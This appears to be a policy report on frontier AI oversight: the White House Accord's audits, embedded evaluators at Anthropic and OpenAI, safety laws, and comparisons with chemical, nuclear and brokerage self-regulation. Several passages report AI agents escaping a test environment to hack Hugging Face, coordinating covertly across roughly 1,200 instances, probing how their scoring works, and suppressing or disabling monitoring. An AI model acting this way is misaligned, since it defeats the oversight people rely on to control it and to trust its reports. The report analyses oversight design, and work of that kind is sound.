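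The Banks and Schiff exemption, as reported, covers only information sharing. It would let a developer safely warn its rivals that a model had failed a dangerous test. If the rivals then agreed to stop work together, they would still depend on a court finding the agreement reasonable. Alaga and Schuett think separate agreements between each developer and a third party would avoid this problem, though they add that they are not competition lawyers. A regulator with the power to order a pause would avoid it more reliably, because the developers would be obeying an order rather than agreeing among themselves.

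## Can outsiders check what developers say?

Developers, governments and the public usually can't test a claim that a company's unreleased model is dangerous, because they can't see the model. Somebody independent would have to inspect the company from the inside and report back. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 agreed to something like this, and Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to let outside evaluators work among their staff.

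### The White House Accord

The Accord, about a page long, commits each company to four layers of control, so that someone other than the people running the safety measures checks whether those measures work. Officials met the signatories on 3 December, and the White House then announced dates (CNA, 2026).

| Layer | What each company agreed to do | Date announced on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
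| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Let an outsider assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes any faults | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

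The deadlines are less demanding than they look. A company can meet the 31 December deadline by hiring an auditor who has not yet examined anything, and the White House announced no date for a first audit result. The board committee's review and the minimum standards are due on the same date, so a committee could meet before there were any standards to review. An auditor hired on the last permitted day would have one month to prepare a report for the committee.

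The text itself has larger gaps. The National Law Review points out that the Accord provides for no penalties, no supervising agency and no government certification. President Trump called it "morally binding", and it is binding only in that sense. It sets no qualifications for auditors and no test of their independence, and it doesn't require anyone to publish the findings, so the public may have only the company's word that it passed. It also doesn't specify what the board committee must do if the auditor finds something serious. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the government appoints no common auditor and there is no single method of testing, so the six audits may not be comparable.

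Some of this is excusable in a short voluntary document. The National Law Review also sees an advantage in the Accord's approach, because a duty to have working controls and let outsiders test them may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal.

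Avani Desai, who runs the auditing firm Schellman, argued in Fortune that two developers could fulfil the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour (Desai, *Schellman CEO*, 2026). One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was now reviewing. Another might agree a narrow scope, and customers could then mistake a favourable report on a few safeguards for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work.

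Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would probably gain business from the rules she proposes. But The National Law Review describes the same gaps, and a calculation supports her main point. Suppose that a strict auditor screens out careless companies as well as the pledge with inspections did in the first section's invented example, and that a lenient auditor does no better than the free pledge. A pass from the strict auditor then raises an observer's confidence that a company is careful from 50% to 83%, while a pass from the lenient one raises it to only 54%. If the two kinds of auditor are equally common and outsiders can't tell them apart, any pass raises it to about 66%. Careful companies that chose the strict auditor then get too little credit and careless ones that chose the lenient auditor get too much, so both have a reason to hire the lenient auditor next time.

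Federal officials could still fill in the details. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the administration's task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to work out how the government should respond to AI. It commissioned a study from the president's science council, whose topics include "model control and accountability". Sacks co-chairs that council and has called Amodei's proposals regulatory capture, so the council seems unlikely to recommend strict mandatory audits. The president describes the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

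### Evaluators inside the companies

Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) for embedded evaluators, who get access comparable to an employee's. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught them. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of a model in use, and a tester who has only the model can't examine those procedures.

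Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October that a team from METR had started work, about a month after Amodei made his pledge on 12 September. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have offices, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to those redactions without revealing the redacted material.

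Earlier in the same week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more open as the talks went on, according to a person familiar with them. Other evaluators got less favorable terms than METR. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier while it reviews one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

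For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers received five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, a draft of an internal review, and written answers to more than two dozen questions. In an earlier pilot with Anthropic, METR also interviewed key employees. Such reviewers can catch weak reasoning in the documents they receive, but they learn about a problem only if somebody tells them or they think to ask. The new embedded team can also come across problems by accident. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks.

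OpenAI's programme started a month later and is narrower. In September Altman had promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with separate tasks:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and the two have provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.
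- Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI models behave, will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will help with monitoring and debugging during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

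Goodfire's task is closer to contract work than to an audit, though it will publish some findings. Critics think the other three also fall short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that "Nobody has access to internal Slack," the company's messaging system. Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation gets substantive. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

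The approved list can keep assessors away from people who know about a problem. Suppose ten people in a department of 100 know about a fault the company would prefer to keep quiet. Assessors who interview 20 people chosen at random have about a 90% chance of meeting at least one of the ten. If the company chooses the 20, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the assessors can't tell which. Apollo can suggest names, which helps if it already has some idea of who knows what.

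Apollo's publication terms are more carefully drawn. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, according to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to disclose such limits as essential. OpenAI might refuse for innocent reasons, but readers would at least know which claim to examine further.

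Mowshowitz thinks the programme is valuable and the assessors are well chosen, but that it does not meet Altman's commitment. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the Accord but not Altman's pledge. The Accord requires only some kind of independent assessment, so the programme may well satisfy it. A company that has made a strong promise and a weak one can then say it is keeping its promises when it has kept only the weak one.

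The two companies also seem to differ in how safe their staff feel about talking to outsiders. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't settle who is right. Either way, an employee who thinks that talking to an assessor could get them fired will probably say less, whatever the contract permits.

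### What an assessor can prove

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators focus on specific claims. A developer states what it believes about its models' safety, and the evaluator tries to verify or disprove it. Apollo will assess four claims at OpenAI: that training did not encourage models to subvert controls, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

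This is much better than asking whether a company is "safe", because a claim of this kind can be proved wrong. One clear attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. Confirming it is much harder. If assessors read 3,000 randomly chosen records of a model at work and find no attempts, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. If the company's agents carried out a million such tasks that month, they could still have made up to about 1,000 attempts. Automated searches can cover far more records, but they find only the patterns that somebody has thought to look for.

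Developers also decide which claims to put forward. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically infeasible to share, raises security risks or would expose intellectual property, and the assessment covers only agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An assessor might confirm all four claims about the models it saw and miss a problem in another.

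### The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most substantial independent report so far came after an accident. On 21 July OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR reported that about 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

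METR also concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. If they had only wanted the answers, the developer might have fixed the problem by protecting those better. But agents that investigate how their work is scored may do so on any scored task, including those used in training.

OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, so it is hard to say how much of this the public would have learned from the company alone. Knowing that METR was also investigating may have made OpenAI's report more candid. The clearest benefit of METR's involvement is that the account of motives came from a group with less to lose from it. A developer describing its own incident will be tempted to present itself as unlucky, or as the first to find a problem that all developers share, rather than as careless.

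METR described its investigation as brief. A month earlier, it had published an outline of what a thorough one would need. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a thorough investigation involves examining transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too. Korbak, one of the employees dismissed in October, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack, so investigators can lose a source even when they have access.

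People can also investigate only the incidents they know about. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents at OpenAI. A thorough report on one of them explains how the company's controls failed that time but gives little indication of how often they fail.

### How much assurance each route gives

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, offers a scale for comparing these arrangements. In an audit, as the paper defines it, a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously checks whether a developer's safety claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, and at each higher level the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor examines particular systems for a limited time. At AAL-4, checking is continuous and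 should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

The levels in the table are rough judgements based on the published terms, and Brundage and colleagues did not rate these programmes.

| Route | What the checker can see | Who reads the result | What follows a bad finding | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under the Accord | Whatever the company and auditor agree | The board committee | The committee should see that the company fixes the fault | Anything from below AAL-1 upwards |
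| METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Unredacted documents, written answers, some interviews | The public | Criticism in the published review | AAL-1 |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed models, periods and employees | The public, after redactions | Publication; OpenAI decides what to change | AAL-1 |
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what internal risk teams see | The public, after narrow redactions | Publication; Anthropic decides what to change | AAL-1, moving towards AAL-2 |

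None of these arrangements comes close to AAL-4. A developer that wanted to deceive an assessor could keep the evidence in a part of the company that the assessor never visits. This limits how far rivals can rely on the arrangements. A customer may only need to know that a company is probably careful, but a developer deciding whether to hold back a model worth billions needs to know that its rival isn't secretly training a bigger one. An evaluator with a broad view of Anthropic might notice a secret training run, but one allowed to look only at agreed models at OpenAI might miss it even while doing its job properly.

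The Paris declaration of November, which promises disclosure, is harder to judge. Disclosure gives critics information to examine, but it's still the company's own account, which is what an audit is supposed to check. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were planning in September would test the most powerful models before release. If Apollo is right about the Hugging Face attack, this testing would come too late to catch similar incidents, unless the body also examines models during training.

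Financial ties complicate outside checks. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, is to serve as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. The two already had a joint business group. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer it assesses. Anthropic seems to agree that the arrangement is imperfect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company acknowledged in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

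Non-profit evaluators are in a stronger position if they can fund their own work. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly for risk assessments and incident investigations. It can refuse to work with a developer that offers bad terms, which may have helped it get good ones. But developers still decide which evaluators get access, and an organisation that writes a damaging report may not be invited back, even if it took no money from the developer.

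Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and rules out those who hold equity in the company. Clubic reports that Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting that the parallel isn't exact. An important difference is that bank examiners answer to an authority that chose them and can order the bank to change, whereas METR can publish its findings but Anthropic decides what to do about them.

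### Turning statements into legal duties

Laws can supply the consequences that the Accord lacks. Several now attach penalties to statements that developers used to make voluntarily.

| Law | What it requires | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it; they may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance | $1 million per violation | From 1 January 2026 |
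| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From 1 January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and give regulators accurate information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

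California's ban on misleading statements most directly affects whether a safety statement is evidence. Before 2026, a company that falsely said it was following its safety framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a general deception claim. Now it also breaks a specific law. Careless companies should be less willing to say this, so the statement should be stronger evidence than before. The effect is weaker where the framework requires little of the company. As Gallagher noted, the document Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers.

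The EU gives companies a different incentive to put promises in writing. Developers that sign its voluntary code of practice can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the law but has to show its compliance in some other way.

The penalties differ enormously in size. Suppose a careless developer with a turnover of €20 billion could avoid a delay costing €100 million by ignoring its own framework. A fine of about $1 million wouldn't deter it even if it were certain to be caught, though several violations at once would cost more. The European maximum would be €600 million, so the delay would be cheaper if the chance of a full fine exceeded one in six. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the chance of being caught would have to be higher than that to deter the developer.

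Enforcement has barely begun. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework called for. OpenAI disputed the accusation. On 30 September an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission had opened an industry-wide probe of AI developers. The probe lets the Commission demand documents that volunteer auditors cannot, but it may end without a case.

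The first big test is the lawsuit that California Attorney General Bonta filed against OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that the company "misled and endangered the public" (California Attorney General's office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The claims reported in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* rest on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than frontier AI. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that its testing was under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that its agents were escaping. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI answered that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major developer has identified,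 and that it has been transparent about the incident.

According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Losing those profits could cost OpenAI far more than a $1 million fine. A win for Bonta would give every developer reason to check its public assurances against what its engineers are doing, but if he loses because OpenAI's assurances were too general to be false, companies will learn to keep theirs general too.

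The suit also shows how the law can discourage candour. Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. A company that had found the same fault and not disclosed it would have given him less evidence.

A duty to report solves part of this problem, because staying silent then breaks the law too. California's law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If an incident puts lives in imminent danger, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency, within 24 hours. Reports to the office are exempt from public records requests, so rivals and the public can't read them. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without company names,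 so readers could learn that an incident happened but not which developer had it.

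## What voluntary safety pledges achieved in other industries

Nobody knows yet how many AI incidents safety pledges have prevented, because most pledges date from 2023 or later and no agency collects comparable figures on AI harms. Other industries have longer records. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and stockbrokers have all agreed to regulate themselves, with very different levels of enforcement.

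### Responsible Care: a pledge without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. Distrust like this is typical of industries that adopt environmental codes. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed them only where citizens and governments think an industry is unsafe or can't control itself.

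The chemical industry's trade association launched its code, Responsible Care, in the late 1980s. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six sets of management practices. A company had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but it decided how much to cut. It also graded its own progress each year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described its approach to enforcement as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association threatened to expel companies that persistently ignored the code but never did.

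King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, taken from a federal database to which larger plants must report their toxic emissions. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They also compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business.

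Firms that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to join. Before 1990, members and non-members were cutting emissions at about the same rate. Afterwards, non-members' yearly cuts grew by about 11 percentage points and members' by less than 2, after allowing for size and other differences. King and Lenox suggest that campaigners and officials may have turned their attention to non-members. They also think membership worked as a kind of insurance, because a company that had an accident could cite the code as proof that it took care.

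The evidence that the programme did harm is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. When King and Lenox compared the same companies before and after they joined or left, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though few companies had done either. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt more directly with the problem that companies choose whether to join, by looking for reasons to join that were unrelated to the plant being studied. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of local pressure forcing Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work, and its Louisiana plant becomes a member's plant for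 reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing such plants with similar non-member plants should isolate the effect of membership.

The published study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset three to four years of average decline. The size of the effect is uncertain, because an earlier draft, with fewer plants, found no significant average change in pollution per employee.

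### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

The same two economists found a much more favourable result on safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), which covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of 69.3%. When they matched members' plants with similar ones outside the programme, the estimated reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

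The larger figure should be treated with some caution. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, a presentation of the research, shows that members' plants had more accidents than the others, 1.59 per 100 plants a year compared with 1.12. The estimated benefit depends on a calculation that members would otherwise have had 4.31. The result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone could produce one at least as strong up to one time in ten. The reduction in fatal accidents was not significant even at that level.

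If the difference between the pollution and accident results is real, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for it. A company that prevents an accident avoids lawsuits and higher insurance premiums, and its workers want to protect their own lives. Much of the improvement in safety comes from managers paying more attention, which the programme encouraged by making chief executives sign the reports and answer to one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution usually requires new equipment, and because the law did not restrict several of the chemicals, a company could spend a lot on cutting them and gain little.

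The reduction in accidents may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, applied a similar method to data from 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction among members. Early members may have made the easy improvements first, or other companies may have caught up.

### What outside certification changed

By the 1990s the programme had a credibility problem. In 1992 campaigners from the Public Interest Research Group asked 192 plants run by members nine questions about policies the plants were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question, so about one plant in ten did what the code required. When the press covered King and Lenox's findings ten years later, the industry replied that it had already replaced the old codes and introduced outside checks, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua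 study finds pollution problems* (2002).

Those checks became compulsory in 2005. Accredited auditors had to visit each member's headquarters and plants, and members had to renew their certificates every three years. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change, using plants outside the programme as the comparison group, and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) used a similar method to study accidents at 1,136 plants and also found no significant effect.

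One likely reason is that the auditors certified management systems. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in a draft of *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, explain that companies had to show they had procedures for setting and meeting goals, but the standard did not set a level of emissions. The law also covered 75% of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left the auditors less to add.

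Certification has worked better outside Responsible Care. Vidovic and colleagues cite two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. This contrast is puzzling because Responsible Care modelled its certificate on ISO 14001. Perhaps a certificate is more informative when a company chose to get it than when its trade association required it.

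### Nuclear power: inspection by peers with a regulator behind them

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 led US nuclear operators to found the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every operator joined. INPO's teams, which include staff borrowed from other operators, spend about two weeks at each plant, roughly every two years. They watch people work, compare this with the best practice elsewhere, and rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

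INPO can't fine operators, but their shared insurance company uses its ratings in setting premiums and requires customers to belong to INPO. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, requires operators to carry property insurance, so a company that lost its INPO membership would have serious trouble meeting that requirement. The chief executives also see one another's ratings at a private annual meeting. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO, Joseph Rees describes embarrassment in front of peers as one of its strongest tools.

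Rees took his title from the operators' belief that an accident at any plant would harm them all. After Three Mile Island, the NRC stopped issuing new licences for a time and ordered expensive changes at every plant. Under a 1975 law, every operator also had to contribute up to $5 million per reactor if the costs of an accident anywhere exceeded the damaged plant's own insurance, and Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988. Most operators were local monopolies with prices set by state officials, so an operator could help another without losing customers to it.

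Peer pressure alone sometimes failed. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. The NRC closed the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the operating company's directors condemning its management, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice passed its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one case. Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet" and thought INPO's success depended on it.

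US reactors became more reliable. The average reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, and fewer than twice a year by the early 1990s. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because the NRC was tightening its own rules at the same time. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that when almost all firms in an industry adopt a programme together, as firms in concentrated industries tend to, researchers have no comparison group.

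Critics also object to the secrecy. Public Citizen, a consumer group, sued for INPO reports that the NRC held, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Defenders reply that operators would be less frank if the public could read the reports. The system can still miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving less than half an inch of lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had developed over years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

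### Stockbrokers: a private body with legal powers

The AI standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to The Straits Times. FINRA is a private organisation paid for by the firms it polices, but membership is hardly voluntary, because federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to join a registered association, which in practice means FINRA. It writes rules for its more than 3,000 member firms, inspects them, and can fine or suspend them or ban individuals from the industry. In 2021 it fined the trading company Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to repay customers about $13 million.

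The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject most of them, and a firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Legislators who wanted a private body to keep AI models off the market would probably have to give a public agency the final decision.

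Legal powers have not eliminated misconduct. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), a study of FINRA's public records by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct and that a third of those were repeat offenders. About half lost their jobs after an offence, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year. FINRA also missed Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme, the largest known, although his firm was a member. The fraud took place in an advisory business outside FINRA's authority, and the SEC, which did have authority, failed to act on detailed warnings.

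*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) concludes from the financial record that self-regulators can play a narrow role in AI but can't replace public oversight. Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and submission would become a legal requirement once the tests had been shown to work (TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*). Until then, the proposed body would be funded like FINRA but lack its powers. It would also have no authority over models that developers use only internally, much as FINRA had none over Madoff's advisory business.

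Stock exchanges are self-regulators too. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange asked the SEC to approve standards requiring yearly independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards, with public reports (Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026)). If these standards work like ordinary listing rules, a developer could avoid them by listing elsewhere.

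### How AI development compares

| | Responsible Care | Nuclear operators | Stockbrokers | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | Toxic emissions and serious accidents, which plants must report | Automatic shutdowns and other faults, which operators must report | Complaints, penalties and dismissals, many on public record | Test results and incidents, mostly as developers describe them |
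| Sanctions | Peer pressure; a threat of expulsion that nobody carried out | Peer pressure, insurance costs, and a regulator that can close plants | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with the SEC behind them | Damage to reputation, lawsuits, and fines under a few new laws |
| Number of firms | About 130 members among 1,500 firms in 1990 | Every operator, several dozen in all | More than 3,000 | About a dozen |
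| Harm to the rest when one fails | Mainly to reputation | Reputation, new rules and shared liability | Small, apart from a shared compensation fund | Severe in a catastrophe; otherwise rivals may gain |

Nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study on AI developers today. It was possible because the law made members and non-members report their emissions the same way, plant by plant. AI developers have no such duty, and a dozen companies would be too few for a reliable statistical comparison anyway. The nuclear industry's approach is easier to copy. Automatic shutdowns were common and usually harmless, so operators could track them without waiting for a disaster. Developers could similarly agree to count how many times per million tasks their agents try to get around a restriction, provided they all defined an attempt the same way and let somebody check the count.

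The difference between accidents and pollution probably applies to AI as well. Developers have good commercial reasons to stop agents from deleting customers' files, just as chemical companies had reasons to prevent explosions. Slowing a training run is more like cutting unregulated pollution, because the company pays and most of the benefit goes to others. The chemical industry's record suggests that voluntary pledges will help with the first kind of problem and do little about the second. Developers have tended to keep the easy promises and weaken their pledges to pause, which fits that expectation.

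Responsible Care attracted the worst performers, but it is less clear that AI pledges do. xAI and DeepSeek, which did not join the White House commitments, have scored lower than the leading signatories, though the scores depend on what companies publish. King and Lenox warned that a shared code can make good and bad companies look alike, and this may still apply among the signatories.

The certification results are a warning about the audits planned under the White House Accord. An auditor who confirms only that a developer has a monitoring team and a procedure for reporting faults would repeat what the chemical industry's auditors did. The Accord asks for more than that but leaves the method open. Testing whether the monitors catch agents that misbehave on purpose would be closer to measuring an outcome. Illinois will require yearly independent compliance audits from 2028, according to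 Tam's *United States*, and will also have to choose what the auditors examine.

In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King says effective programmes rely on impartial checks and on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. AI developers face some of that pressure in California, New York and the EU, but no US agency does for them what the NRC does for INPO. The lawsuit against OpenAI might lead to a court order, but the order would come after the harm and apply to only one company.

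Having few firms can help, because a dozen chief executives can meet in one room, as INPO's did, and each can see whether the others are contributing. But it also makes an industry-funded body fragile. If six developers paid equal shares, one of them could remove a sixth of the budget by leaving, whereas the average FINRA member pays less than a thousandth of FINRA's budget. A developer could also leave a voluntary body whenever it disliked a result, while FINRA's members can't leave and stay in business.

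INPO's success is hard to copy mainly because its members did not compete for customers. If OpenAI restricts or shelves a model, its rivals can sell to customers who wanted it. Competition does not always undermine safety, though. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found that safety did not get worse when about half of US reactors passed to companies selling power on open markets, and by some measures it improved. But the NRC still regulated those companies, and they still shared the cost of one another's accidents.

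Legislators could create a similar link between AI developers by making all of them contribute when one causes damage that exceeds its own insurance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at one developer would send $500 million of business to a rival, which would also owe $1 billion towards the damage. The rival would lose $500 million overall, so it would have reason to help prevent the accident by passing on a warning or demanding an inspection. But the developer that caused the accident would pay less of the cost, which could make it more careless. The nuclear law limits this problem by using the operator's own insurance first, but insurers can price the risk of a reactor more easily than that of a model whose abilities nobody has seen before.
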